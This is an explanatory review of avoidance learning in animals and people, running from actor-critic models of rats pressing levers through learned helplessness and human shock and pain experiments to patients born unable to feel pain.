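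In this worked example, a rat hears a warning and can press a lever or wait. The penalties come from *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning*, which assigns a shock −4 or −8 and subtracts 0.2 for the effort of a press. This example uses −8 for the shock. All values and preferences start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The trial ends after the outcome, so there is no next value to add.

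| Trial | Action | Prediction error | New value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits, gets a shock | −8 − 0 = −8 | −4 |
| 2 | Waits, gets a shock | −8 − (−4) = −4 | −6 |
| 3 | Presses, no shock | −0.2 − (−6) = +5.8 | −3.1 |
| 4 | Presses, no shock | −0.2 − (−3.1) = +2.9 | −1.65 |
| 5 | Presses, no shock | −0.2 − (−1.65) = +1.45 | −0.93 |
| Much later | Presses, no shock | 0 | −0.2 |

The third trial resolves the puzzle. Pressing takes effort and produces nothing good, but the outcome is still much better than the −6 the critic had predicted. The prediction error is therefore positive, which strengthens the actor's preference for pressing. Lloyd and Dayan thus distinguish a good outcome from one that is only better than expected.

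After this, the value of the warning rises towards −0.2. If that value represents fear, the rat becomes less afraid as it gets better at avoidance, much as Kamin, Brimer and Black found. Fear fades faster in the model than in their rats because the model's learning rate is high. In Mowrer's theory, the avoidance response then loses its reward and should fade. In the actor-critic model, a prediction error of zero leaves the actor's preferences unchanged, so the response persists.

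The actor adds half of each prediction error to its preference for the action the rat has just taken. By the end, its preference is 5.8 for pressing and −6 for waiting. Under a softmax with a temperature of 1, the rat would wait only about once in 133,000 trials. Turning off the shock changes nothing as long as the rat keeps pressing. If it waits and no shock comes, the outcome is only 0.2 better than expected, so the preference for waiting rises by just 0.1. If the shock were still on, waiting would produce an error of −7.8 and bring back much of the fear.

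If the shock is −4 and the first two trials are the same, the gap between the preferences is 5.8 instead of 11.8, and the rat waits about once in 330 trials. In the model, avoidance of mild shocks should therefore fade sooner than avoidance of severe ones, which may be why Solomon's dogs were so persistent.

The model can also handle a response that only reduces the rate of shock. In Herrnstein and Hineline's arrangement, with a discount of 0.9 per two-second step and the same −8, a rat that never presses faces a value of

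$$V_{\text{high}} = \frac{0.3 \times (-8)}{1-0.9} = -24$$

A single press puts it in the safer state until the next shock, which is worth

$$V_{\text{low}} = \frac{0.1 \times (-8 + 0.9 \times (-24))}{1-0.9 \times 0.9} \approx -15.6$$

Both values are bad, but moving from one to the other is an improvement of about 8.4, which is enough to reward a press without any safe moment or separate warning.

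The simple version fails to predict two effects of blocking the response. Suppose the experimenter removes the lever once the value of the warning has reached −0.2. The critic stores one value for the warning whether or not the lever is there, so the rat should stay calm, but animals in this situation become afraid again. Blocking the response also reduces avoidance. In the simple version, however many times the rat waits without a shock, its preference for waiting can rise by only 0.2 in total, which is far too little to stop it pressing when the lever returns. An animal with a model of what happens if it waits would show both effects, because it would expect a shock when it can't respond and would change that expectation when none came.

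Real rats also lose more of what they have learned than the model does, or at least need time to "warm up". Ordinary laboratory rats often avoid poorly at the start of a session, even if they finished the previous one well. If avoidance depended only on a stored preference, every rat would avoid perfectly from the start. A strain of rats prone to anxiety does not show this slow start.

### Dopamine and avoidance

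Lloyd and Dayan associate the critic with the ventral striatum and, more tentatively, the actor with the dorsal striatum. Dopamine cells in the midbrain send signals to both regions. If dopamine carries the prediction error, it should fall when a warning first comes to predict a shock and rise when the rat avoids the shock.

Oleson and Cheer describe a rise in dopamine at the warning. The critic in the example would not produce this rise; at best, its error at the warning would shrink to nearly zero as the rat learned to cope. Dopamine also affects how vigorously an animal acts, so the rise may help the rat start pressing. Or a rat confident of success may treat the warning as a chance to reach safety. Measuring dopamine only during avoidance can't easily separate these explanations, because a rat that avoids well both expects to succeed and acts quickly.

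### Some responses are much easier to learn

In 1970, the American psychologist Robert Bolles argued that experimenters should not treat the choice of avoidance response as arbitrary. Frightened animals fall back on a few inborn responses, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, which he called species-specific defence reactions. A rat quickly learns to avoid a shock by running, because it is already inclined to run, but takes far longer to learn to avoid one by moving its tail. Rats in a running wheel also learn to avoid shocks much more quickly by running than by rearing up on their hind legs, although the wheel, the warning and the shock are the same.

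Bolles pointed out that a predator in the wild does not give its prey dozens of practice trials. He concluded that an animal may need to learn only which stimuli mean danger, and that it then defends itself without having to learn how. If the first defence fails, the harm that follows suppresses it and the animal tries another. On this view, a rat learns an unnatural response such as rearing mainly because everything else it tried led to a shock.

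The theory goes too far in treating the failure of other responses as all that matters, because rats learn to press a bar faster when there is a safe place at the end. With the right preparation, rats can also become very good at responses that are not natural defences. In *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, rats that already pressed levers for food and for the company of another rat learned to press first to end a shock, and then to prevent it. By the end, they failed to respond on only about one trial in twelve. The median successful avoider pressed 2.37 seconds into the trial. The theory is also vague about how frightened an animal has to be before its range of responses narrows.

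Bolles's main point holds despite these objections, and sometimes an inborn response can override learning. In a 1967 experiment by William Morse and colleagues, squirrel monkeys on a leash pulled and bit at it when they got a shock to the tail. The researchers then arranged the shocks so that pulling the leash could bring the next one sooner. A learner that simply avoided punishment would have stopped pulling. But the shocks themselves made the monkeys pull, so they kept pulling, more and more as the next shock approached, and got shocks earlier than they needed to.

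Something similar happens with food. Pigeons that have learned that a light predicts food will peck at the light, and many go on pecking even when pecking prevents the food from coming. These cases show how an inborn response that has been useful across a species' history can be harmful in a situation the species did not evolve to handle. The same could happen to a robot whose withdrawal movement pressed the switch that heated the plate.

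### Some dangers are easier to connect with their causes

Inheritance also affects which cues an animal learns to avoid. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats flavoured water from a tube that set off a flash of light and a click at each lick. Some rats later became ill from radiation or a drug, and others got a shock while drinking. The researchers then tested the flavour separately from the light and noise.

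| | Avoids the flavour | Avoids the light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rats that became ill | Yes | Little |
| Rats that got a shock | Little | Yes |

All the rats had experienced both kinds of cue, so neither the flavour nor the flash was too weak to notice. The rats connected each harm more easily with one kind of cue. This makes sense because bad food has a taste and makes an animal sick, whereas an attack comes with sights and sounds and hurts the skin. Dunlap and Stephens's experimental fruit flies evolved to learn more readily about whichever cues were reliable, which suggests how such a bias could arise.

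Rats can also learn to avoid a flavour after a single illness that begins an hour or more after tasting it. A general-purpose learner that discounted past events by 10% a minute would give a flavour tasted an hour before the illness less than 0.2% of the weight it gave an event just before it. It would also have to consider everything that had happened in between. The rat's evolved tendency to link illness to taste rules out most of the wrong causes. A robot with similar built-in links is likely to miss dangers when the warning comes from a sensor that its engineers didn't think was relevant.

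### Freezing gets in the way

A rat that freezes at a warning can't press a lever or run to another compartment. Freezing, a Pavlovian response, therefore competes with the avoidance the rat needs to learn. The two depend on partly different circuits in the amygdala, a brain region important for fear.

Gabriel Lázaro-Muñoz, Joseph LeDoux and Christopher Cain demonstrated this in 2010 with Sidman's task. Rats with damage to the lateral or basal amygdala had difficulty learning to avoid. When rats that were poor avoiders received damage to the central amygdala, which drives freezing, they froze less and began to avoid. These rats had apparently been able to learn the response, but freezing had kept them from using it. After long training, rats no longer needed the lateral and basal amygdala to keep avoiding, which again suggests that avoidance depends less on fear once it is established than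 while it is being learned.

A simulation in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* shows how freezing can sustain itself. A simulated rat sees one of two cues and can press a lever, pull a chain or do nothing. With the red cue, pressing the lever always prevents the shock. With the black cue, the best option is to pull the chain, which prevents the shock only 20% of the time. Freezing never helps. The rat soon learns to press the lever at the red cue, its fear falls, and its goal-directed system stays in control. At the black cue, even the best choice usually ends in a shock, so the cue becomes more frightening. Fear makes the rat freeze, which brings another shock and more fear. The rat ends up doing nothing, even though pulling the chain would prevent some of the shocks.

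### Learned helplessness

Dogs can fall into much the same state after shocks they could not control. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to escape traumatic shock*, used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group received 64 shocks in a hammock and could end each one by pressing a panel with their heads. Each dog in the second group was yoked to one in the first, as in Horridge's cockroach experiment, and its panel did nothing. The third group got no shocks at this stage.

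A day later, all the dogs went into a shuttle box where jumping the barrier would end or prevent a shock. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of the ten trials. None of the dogs that had been able to end their shocks failed that often. Since each pair had received the same shocks, the obvious explanation was the yoked dogs' lack of control over them.

Seligman and Maier thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference, and carried this expectation to the new box. Others thought that uncontrollable shocks had made freezing stronger, so the dogs moved too little to discover that jumping worked. Dragging helpless dogs across the barrier many times usually got them jumping again, which fits both explanations because the dragging gave them evidence that jumping worked and also made them move.

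The simulation makes the first interpretation precise by defining a situation's controllability as the size of the punishment multiplied by how much the best action raises the chance of avoiding it. For a shock of size 1, a lever that always works gives a controllability of 1, the chain gives 0.2, and a useless panel gives 0. The agent also keeps a running average of controllability across situations. If this average starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new value, it reaches about 0.94 after 20 shocks that the agent can fully control, or about 0.06 after 20 that it can't control at all. With the lower average, the agent enters the next situation strongly inclined to freeze.

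In 2016, Steven Maier and Seligman reversed their original explanation. They now argue that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged harm, and that animals instead learn that they have control. The evidence comes mostly from rats. Long series of shocks activate serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a region in the brainstem, and these cells suppress escape. If the rat can end the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the serotonin cells. When experimenters silenced that part of the cortex while rats were controlling their shocks, the rats later behaved as helplessly as yoked ones. When experimenters activated it during uncontrollable shocks, the rats later escaped normally.

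These interventions are much better evidence than the dogs' behaviour because they change the proposed cause and leave the shocks unchanged. They also fit raised-maze experiments reviewed by Krypotos and colleagues, in which serotonin inhibited escape but strengthened the more passive avoidance of staying in the enclosed arm. But the interventions don't rule out that animals can also learn to expect no control. The revised theory allows for something like this in the longer term, and showing that passivity can arise without such an expectation does not prove that it always does.

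Uncontrollable shocks also impaired later learning in Grau's rats with severed spinal cords, so some of the harm must arise in the spinal cord itself rather than in the prefrontal cortex.

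## Laboratory experiments on avoidance in people

People can report what they expect to happen if they stop an avoidance action, which a rat pressing a lever can't do. Experimenters can also tell people the rules, scan their brains and give them drugs. These experiments offer new ways to investigate why someone keeps acting to avoid a harm that never comes.

### Avoided harm and reward in the brain

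One answer to this puzzle is that preventing harm is itself rewarding. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, tested this by scanning the brains of 16 people as they chose between pairs of abstract images. On reward trials, the chosen image could win them a dollar, and on avoidance trials it could prevent the loss of a dollar. The better image in each pair did so 60% of the time and the worse one 30%.

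The medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that responds to money and other rewards, became more active after a win or an avoided loss and less active after a loss or a missed win. An avoided loss and a missed win left the participant with the same amount of money and a blank screen, so the difference in activity must come from what else could have happened.

A prediction error could also produce this pattern. But the error from a win should shrink as participants come to expect winning, and the brain's response to wins did not shrink in the second half of the experiment. Kim and colleagues conclude that the region responds to success itself. Checking whether the response shrinks works less well for avoided losses. Even the better image led to a loss 40% of the time, so if a loss counts as −1, a participant who had learned this would expect −0.4 and get a prediction error of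 +0.4 from each avoided loss. The error would have been 0 at the start, when participants expected nothing, so a prediction error would also produce a lasting response to avoided losses.

Participants hardly learned to avoid losses. Their preference for the better image was only just significant on a one-tailed test. They also still lost money occasionally, so the experiment can't explain why Solomon's dogs went on jumping when no shocks came. Kim and colleagues point this out and suggest that habit may take over.

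### Learning from pain and from its absence

In *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain*, Jepma, Roy and colleagues (2022) had 83 people choose between two options on each of 144 trials. Either option could deliver 1.9 seconds of painful heat, at 49 or 50 °C, to the lower leg. The risk from each option changed gradually, so participants had to keep learning. They switched options after 47% of painful trials but only 5% of painless ones.

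Before the task, each participant took a placebo, levodopa (which the brain turns into dopamine) or naltrexone (which blocks opioid receptors). The researchers fitted a model with one learning rate for pain and another for its absence. The last column shows how often the model would choose an option with a 30% risk over one with a 50% risk, after learning both risks.

| Group | Learning rate, pain | Learning rate, no pain | Chooses the safer option |
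|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.72 | 0.32 | 85% |
| Levodopa | 0.66 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Naltrexone | 0.72 | 0.76 | 76% |

If a learner keeps choosing an option that hurts with probability $p$, its estimate of the risk averages

$$\frac{p\,\alpha_{\text{pain}}}{p\,\alpha_{\text{pain}} + (1-p)\,\alpha_{\text{no pain}}}$$

Like the cautious robots described earlier, the placebo group learned faster from bad surprises than from good ones. With the group's learning rates, a true risk of 30% would look like 49%, whereas with equal rates it would look like 30%.

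The evidence that the drugs changed this is less secure. Participants in all three groups received about the same amount of pain and switched about equally often. Jepma and colleagues explain that the drugs made learning more accurate but choices more random, and that these effects cancelled out. Their simulations suggest that the fitting method can separate the two. But the researchers had expected naltrexone to slow learning if it had any effect, and it did the opposite. Both drugs were also compared with the same placebo group of fewer than 30 people. If that group happened to learn unusually slowly from painless trials, both drugs would seem to speed up learning. In an earlier experiment, 23 people who took no drug had a learning rate of 0.44 for painless trials, higher than the placebo group's 0.32 but still lower than their own rate of 0.62 for painful trials.

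The brain scans showed no drug effects but did show different responses to the two kinds of surprise. Unexpected pain mainly involved the brainstem, the amygdala and the insula, a region that responds to pain and other bodily states. Unexpected relief mainly involved frontal and parietal areas of the cortex. The ventral striatum usually carries reward prediction errors, but neither Jepma and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues found that it did so for avoided harm. Avoiding harm may therefore be rewarding without the brain learning from it as it does from money.

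### Planning to avoid shocks

In the experiment by de Wit and colleagues, people stopped protecting a wrist once they knew it was safe, which showed that avoidance can be model-based. In *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018) asked whether people switch between model-based and model-free control. Fifteen participants made two left-or-right choices in a row to reach one of four coloured coins, which brought 0, 1, 2 or 4 shocks.

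In some blocks, the number on the coin always applied, so participants could repeat whatever had worked. In others, a coloured box at the start of each trial showed which coin would keep its number, and every other coin brought four shocks. The colour changed from trial to trial, so participants had to work out a new route each time. A model-free learner fit their choices better in the first kind of block, and a model-based learner fit better in the second.

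Wang and colleagues fitted a model that weights each learner by how reliable its recent predictions have been. It tracks the model-free learner's reliability with a running average of prediction errors, much like the one that controls fear in Mahajan and colleagues' model. This average changed faster in people avoiding shocks than in people who had done the same task for money, which suggests that pain makes people switch more readily between the two kinds of control.

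That comparison is weak. The money group did the task in a scanner in another laboratory, and Wang and colleagues call the result provisional. They also compared six settings of the model and found one difference (p = 0.009), which would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for six tests.

### Avoiding a harmless triangle

Both of these experiments kept delivering pain, whereas *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli* (Boschet, Scherbaum and Pittig, 2022) studied what people do after it stops. Forty people learned that an orange triangle came with an unpleasant shock 75% of the time. Another 40 got a harmless tone instead. Each participant then made 324 choices between a safe option worth 25 cents and a riskier one worth 28 to 250 cents. The riskier option showed the triangle with a stated probability from 0 to 100%. The experimenters delivered no more shocks or tones,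 but didn't tell the participants this.

The shock group chose the safe option on 36% of trials, compared with 16% in the tone group. The difference appeared when the triangle was fairly likely. The estimated rate of avoidance in the shock group fell from 46% to 29% over the experiment, so people learned, but slowly.

Boschet and colleagues also tracked the computer mouse as participants moved it towards their choice. The triangle's probability began to affect the movement about an eighth of a second before the size of the reward did, and its peak effect was more than three times as large. These results depend partly on the probabilities and rewards the researchers chose, and larger rewards might have had a stronger effect.

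Boschet and colleagues did not ask participants whether they still expected shocks. Some may have known that the shocks were over but still preferred not to see the triangle because they had come to dislike the triangle itself.

### How avoidance protects a false belief

*Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which people learned that a cue predicted a shock and that pressing a button prevented it. The researchers then presented the cue repeatedly without shocks, and only one group could still press the button. When the button was later unavailable to everyone, the people in that group still expected a shock and sweated at the cue, while the other group had largely stopped doing both. The researchers call this effect protection from extinction.

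One possible explanation is a simple learning rule in which a person predicts the shock by adding a value for the cue to a value for the button, and any prediction error changes both values equally. The cue's value starts at 1, meaning that when the cue appears alone, the person is certain the shock will come.

| While the shocks are off, the person | Value of the button | Expected shock | First prediction error | Final value of the cue |
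|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | – | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Presses a button that halves the risk | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Presses a button that removes the risk | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a fully effective button, the person expects no shock and gets none, so there is no error to correct. Lovibond and colleagues interpret their result as support for a cognitive account, in which people reason that no shock came because they pressed the button. The table shows that a learner with no such reasoning could produce the same result. Lovibond, Davis and O’Flaherty found in *Protection from extinction in human fear conditioning* that a safety signal also disrupts extinction, even though the participant does nothing to produce it. The same learning rule would explain this too.

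Avoidance does not always prevent the extinction of fear. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent, but in both of its experiments, behaviour that completely ruled out the threat prevented extinction. What an animal gives up to avoid a threat may matter too. The rats that lost their fear normally despite a history of avoidance had to give up food to reach their safe platform, and *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* suggests that this sacrifice kept avoidance from interfering with extinction. An animal that must give up food to stay safe has a reason to leave safety sometimes, and it can then find out that the danger has gone. In two experiments with people in *A dimensional measure of safety behavior*, a competing reward made participants avoid less while they still expected shocks.

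Forcing people to face the cue may not be enough to stop them from avoiding it. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, ran two experiments with 20 people each. A lamp turned blue before a shock, and clicking a red button cancelled the shock. Participants gradually rated the blue lamp as less dangerous, but their danger ratings jumped back up when the researchers removed the button. After the lamp had turned blue 8 or 12 times without a shock, the ratings fell again, though not completely. The researchers then returned the button, and people started clicking again, although less often than before. When the researchers removed the button again, the ratings rose above their level before it returned.

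Vervliet and Indekeu suggest that avoiding the shock made the lamp seem more dangerous. This is plausible, since people may infer danger from their own precautions. But every participant got the button back, so the rise could also have come from another change in the situation.

### When is it worth paying for safety?

Clicking a free button is reasonable if there is any chance of a shock, so Vervliet and Indekeu's participants were not obviously making a mistake. When safety has a price, the answer depends on how likely the shock seems and how much the person dislikes it. If the chance of a shock is $q$ and avoiding it is worth $D$ to the person, paying a price $c$ makes sense when

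$$q\,D > c$$

Participants in Boschet and colleagues' experiment chose between a safe 25 cents and 50 cents with a triangle that had come with 9 shocks in 12 training trials. For someone who would pay 2 euros to avoid a shock, giving up the extra 25 cents is worthwhile while the shock probability $q$ is above 12.5%. If the participant counts all trials equally, $q$ falls below 12.5% after 61 harmless triangles. Someone who always took the riskier option would see about 135 triangles in the experiment, while someone who avoided them would see far fewer and could reasonably stay afraid for longer.

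This participant is very slow to notice change. If the 75% rule still applied, the chance of seeing ten harmless triangles in a row would be about one in a million, so after ten it would make more sense to conclude that the rule had changed. But the shocks might still return, and ruling out a rare danger takes a lot of evidence. If the risk were 1% each time, a person would have to face the triangle about 300 times to have a 95% chance of getting at least one shock.

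Avoiding the triangle once costs 25 cents, but avoiding it 100 times costs 25 euros. A few early tests would risk a shock but could save most of that money. Someone who weighs each choice separately may therefore make decisions that are reasonable individually but unreasonable together. If the harm is death instead of a mild shock, even one test may not be worth the risk.

Boschet and colleagues' experiment can't show that its participants were irrational, because the money was hypothetical while any shock would have been real. Someone who cared only about real consequences had nothing to lose by avoiding the triangle every time. Participants did take more risks for larger sums, so they seem to have valued the imaginary money somewhat. A stronger test would use real money and have participants estimate the chance of a shock before each choice. Avoidance would look irrational if they kept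 giving up more money than their estimates justified, or if those estimates hardly changed after a lot of evidence.

### Escaping from an approaching threat

A person deciding about a triangle has time to think, which someone facing a charging animal may not have. Ohata and Ehrsson (2025), in *Bodily illusion enhances subjective fear of safety-margin violations surrounding the bodily self*, describe a widely used theory in which an animal's defences change over three stages: before a threat appears, after the animal detects it, and when contact is imminent. If people fall back on simpler responses as a threat approaches, their behaviour in the last stage should be less sensitive to its consequences.

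Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Functional sophistication in human escape*, studied human escape in virtual reality with two groups of 29 and 30 people. Participants walked around a real space of 5 by 10 metres while picking virtual fruit. Threats such as a bear, a dog or a rolling rock came towards them, and they could run to a shelter. To escape, they had to start running within either about 1.5 or about 5 seconds.

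People adjusted their escape to the threat. They ran faster from fast animals, and often stopped running if the animal turned away. When they had less time, they ran more often from threats that would have turned away anyway (69–83% of trials, compared with 40–59%). This may be a simpler response, or a sensible decision to run before the animal's path is clear.

In the second group, Sporrer and colleagues changed the rules, using a panther that participants had not met before. An invisible shield sometimes protected participants as well as the shelter did. On the first attack with the shield, one of the 30 participants ran to the shelter, compared with 24 of 30 without the shield. When a sign indicated that raising both hands might stop the panther, nobody ran to the shelter on the first attack, compared with 26 of 30 without the sign. Running therefore depended on its consequences, even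 when participants had 1.5 seconds to act.

Other reactions were less flexible. Even with the shield, participants picked fruit more slowly when the panther appeared (0.8 pieces a second instead of 1.1) and looked around more. But they could learn to change where they looked. In one block, turning the head towards the threat was fatal, which participants had to discover for themselves. Deaths from this cause fell from 90% on the first trial to 19% on the seventh.

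This is good evidence against a fixed flight reflex, but it doesn't show that people can plan an escape in 1.5 seconds. Participants knew about the shield or the sign before the panther appeared, so they could have decided in advance what to do. In a harder test, participants would learn about the shield only once the panther was charging. Sporrer and colleagues accept that people might use simpler methods when they have less than 1.5 seconds. Their experiment doesn't show what happens between that point and contact, when the withdrawal reflex takes over.

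A newer study, *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* (Maithani and Asthana, 2026), doesn't fill the gap. Maithani and Asthana showed 39 people an attacker on an ordinary computer screen, near or far, with or without an escape route. Participants had seven seconds to press one key for "fight" or another for "flight". Reaction times depended on the attacker's distance and the escape route, but participants favoured "fight" in every condition. Maithani and Asthana suggest that this was because nothing bad could happen to them. The trial ended at the key press, so participants didn't need courage or skill to choose "fight".

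In *Exploring the Structure of Human Defensive Responses from Judgments of Threat Scenarios*, people who read written scenarios chose attack more often when the danger was close and immediate, and avoidance more often when it was less so. This fits the three stages, but the answers show only what people think they would do. Attack may also be a sensible choice once escape is impossible, so choosing it doesn't prove that the decision was simple.

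### Protection without injury

Sporrer and colleagues' participants used the raised-hands response successfully without having tried it on a panther before. Eight of the 30 later raised their hands in a different setting with no shelter, where nobody had told them it would work. Instructions can therefore teach people a new response before the first attack, and people can use it in new situations.

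Instructions can also remove avoidance quickly, as they did for the disconnected wrist in de Wit and colleagues' experiment. In Boschet and colleagues' experiment, people had to find out for themselves that the shocks had stopped, and avoidance fell by only about a third over 324 trials. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that these participants kept avoiding more because they lacked information than because they were unable to stop. Repeating the triangle experiment and disconnecting the electrodes while half the participants watch would be a good test of this.

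An instruction can be wrong or out of date. Someone who is wrongly told that a lamp predicts a shock, and who can press a button without penalty to prevent it, may press the button every time and never discover the error. That person would have a false fear without ever having been hurt, whereas learning from experience requires the danger to have been real at least once.

Watching others is another way to learn without injury. Fish can respond to a danger they haven't seen, according to *Neuronal detection of social actions directs collective escape behaviour*. The researchers showed a realistic virtual shoal on a screen to 14 small fish, one at a time. The fish normally stayed close to the shoal, but withdrew when the virtual fish escaped. There was no other threat, so the shoal's movement must have caused the response.

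The fish may only have had an inborn response to sudden movement, but a person who watches someone else get a shock could learn which cue is dangerous, which action prevents the shock, or both. An experiment could separate these by showing one group a person who gets shocks after a blue lamp lights up, and another group a person who also prevents some of the shocks by pressing a lever. If only the second group pressed the lever the first time the lamp lit up for them, they would have learned the action by watching. Moving the lever to the other side would then test whether they had copied a movement or understood what the lever did.

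### Limits of shocks and sample sizes

Experimenters can't ethically injure people or make them believe that they are about to die, so they use mild harms or virtual ones.

| Study | People | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 16 | Loss of a dollar |
| Jepma and colleagues | 83, in three groups | Brief painful heat |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 | Up to four moderately painful shocks |
| Boschet and colleagues | 80, in two groups | Unpleasant shock, not painful |
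| Vervliet and Indekeu | 20 in each of two experiments | Uncomfortable shock, not painful |
| Sporrer and colleagues | 29 and 30 | Virtual death |

Participants choose or approve the strength of the shocks and can leave at any time. They therefore know that the shocks are bearable, while people facing real danger often don't know whether they can bear the harm. In the actor-critic model of the previous section, milder shocks also produce avoidance that fades sooner. These experiments may therefore underestimate how long people keep avoiding something that has seriously hurt them.

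Some experiments involve no physical harm. In the spaceship game used in *Acquisition and Extinction of Human Avoidance Behavior*, players shoot at an enemy for points and hide from attacks on the screen. Such games allow many trials and involve a realistic conflict between gain and safety, but losing points may not cause fear. By contrast, most human studies of fear conditioning measure sweating, startle or expectations but give participants no way to avoid the harm, according to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*.

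The small groups also limit what a negative result can show. With about 27 people per group, as in the drug study, a difference must be at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They could easily have missed smaller effects of the drug on the brain. Larger groups would solve this problem, but they still wouldn't show how people learn from a mistake that could cripple or kill them.

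## Patients who protect themselves too little or too much

Rare mutations take away a person's ability to detect injury, which no ethical experiment could do. Nerve diseases and strokes can remove other parts of a person's protection. Other patients have the opposite problem and keep protecting themselves from a danger that has passed.

### Born without a damage signal

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt pain from a cut, a burn or a broken bone. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, an entry in the online medical reference GeneReviews, puts the prevalence at about one in a million and lists seven genes that can cause the condition. Four of these genes account for few cases, and the table shows the other three.

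| Gene | What goes wrong | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| SCN9A | Nociceptors develop but do not work | No sense of smell |
| NTRK1 | Nociceptors do not develop | No sweating, and usually an intellectual disability |
| PRDM12 | Nociceptors do not develop | Few tears and frequent infections |

Cox, Reimann and colleagues traced an inborn inability to feel pain to the gene SCN9A in six children from three families in northern Pakistan (*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, 2006). Their search began with a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street shows. He died at about 14 after jumping off a house roof.

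The six children, aged 4 to 14, could feel touch, pressure, warmth and the position of their limbs. All had bitten and injured their lips or tongues in their first four years, and two had lost a third of their tongues. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections that were discovered only because the children limped or stopped using a limb.

The mutation removes both the withdrawal reflex and the signal that would teach a child to avoid harm. Doctors can test for the condition by pressing a pen onto a fingernail with a force of 5 to 10 kilograms. Most people pull the hand away, but someone with the condition leaves it there. The reflex circuit in the spinal cord never receives the signal that would set it off, but the circuit itself may be intact, since according to Petersson's theory it develops from touch, which these patients can feel.

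Figures on survival are sparse. Cox and colleagues say there was no reported rise in early deaths in such families. But GeneReviews notes that few male patients are over 20 and links this to risk-taking, picking fights and extreme sports, though it gives no numbers. *Complications in patients with congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, a systematic review of the form without sweating, found patients aged 1 to 38, with a mean of 10.9, but these are ages in published reports and don't show how long people live. Rosemberg and colleagues reviewed 31 such cases in 1994 and found that 20% of the patients had died of very high fever, most before the age of three. Those deaths probably had more to do with the inability to sweat than with the absence of pain.

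### Rules in place of pain

Children with the condition can still learn to avoid some injuries. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes a British girl who bit her fingers without distress while teething. By the age of five she had stopped, because adults had taught and reasoned with her. She also got upset at the sight of blood, so she had at least one visible sign that something was wrong. The older children in Pakistan had learned which events ought to hurt, and acted as if in pain after football tackles.

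Other people provide much of the remaining protection. GeneReviews recommends that parents check for unnoticed injuries every day, guard heaters, fit stair gates and keep the child away from contact sports and hot baths. It also recommends X-rays of the lower spine, hips, knees and ankles every one to three years. These measures replace the missing pain signal with a routine, which works only when someone carries it out.

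Even a patient who can sense a danger may not recognise when it becomes harmful. Zhang, Malik Sharif and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity to pain*, describe five patients who could feel large differences in temperature but could not tell when food was too hot. A robotic gripper with a rough temperature sensor but no threshold for harmful heat would have a similar problem.

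Patients who know a rule may also not move their hand in time. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a man of 42 who often burned his fingers on lit cigarettes. He presumably knew that cigarettes burn, but to avoid burns he would have had to watch each one as it got shorter. Other patients seem to manage much better. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Wheeler, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes a woman of 37 whose childhood injuries were mostly minor.

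### Joints that wear out unnoticed

Rules are least useful against damage that builds up out of sight. The man who burned his fingers developed Charcot joints, which are swollen, unstable and deformed, in his thirties after years of small injuries and painless fractures. According to GeneReviews, almost all older people with congenital insensitivity to pain have them, most often in the ankles, hips and lower back. Neither the patient nor a parent can see a hip wearing out, so they don't know when to apply the rule about resting it.

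Most people with a Charcot joint had normal sensation for decades before diabetes or another disease damaged their nerves. They know from experience not to walk on a broken foot, but that doesn't help if they don't know the foot is broken. A person can learn from past pain which activities are generally dangerous, but still needs information about the body's present condition.

There are two reasons for caution about this argument. First, diabetes also affects circulation, bone and healing, so the missing signal may be only part of the cause. Second, GeneReviews lists no Charcot joints in people with PRDM12 mutations, although they too lack pain from birth. Some of them do feel pain in parts of the body, which may protect them, or destroying a joint may take more than the absence of pain.

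### Pain without the urge to escape

In pain asymbolia, a person can detect and name pain but isn't motivated to avoid it. Congenital insensitivity to pain removes both the reflex and the motivation, whereas asymbolia could in principle remove only the motivation.

Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel published the first case in Vienna in 1928. Their patient, Anna H., was a 73-year-old saleswoman who had had a stroke. Jahn and Steinberg (2020) retell the case in *Die Schmerzasymbolie*. Doctors pricked, pinched and hit her and held a flame to her finger. She noticed everything and said that it hurt, but she remained friendly, sometimes laughed, and offered them other places to prick. She also injured herself with a needle and tweezers, apparently out of curiosity.

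Her withdrawal reflex seems to have been weak but not absent. After very strong stimuli, her arm or leg twitched briefly, and sometimes she drew the limb back very slightly. She never pulled it away forcefully or tried to leave. We would expect a brief twitch if the spinal cord still produced its reflex and the brain added nothing to it. But these descriptions come from bedside observation. To settle the question, someone would have to record the electrical activity of the muscles, as Eckert and colleagues did in healthy people, and compare its timing and size with the normal reflex.

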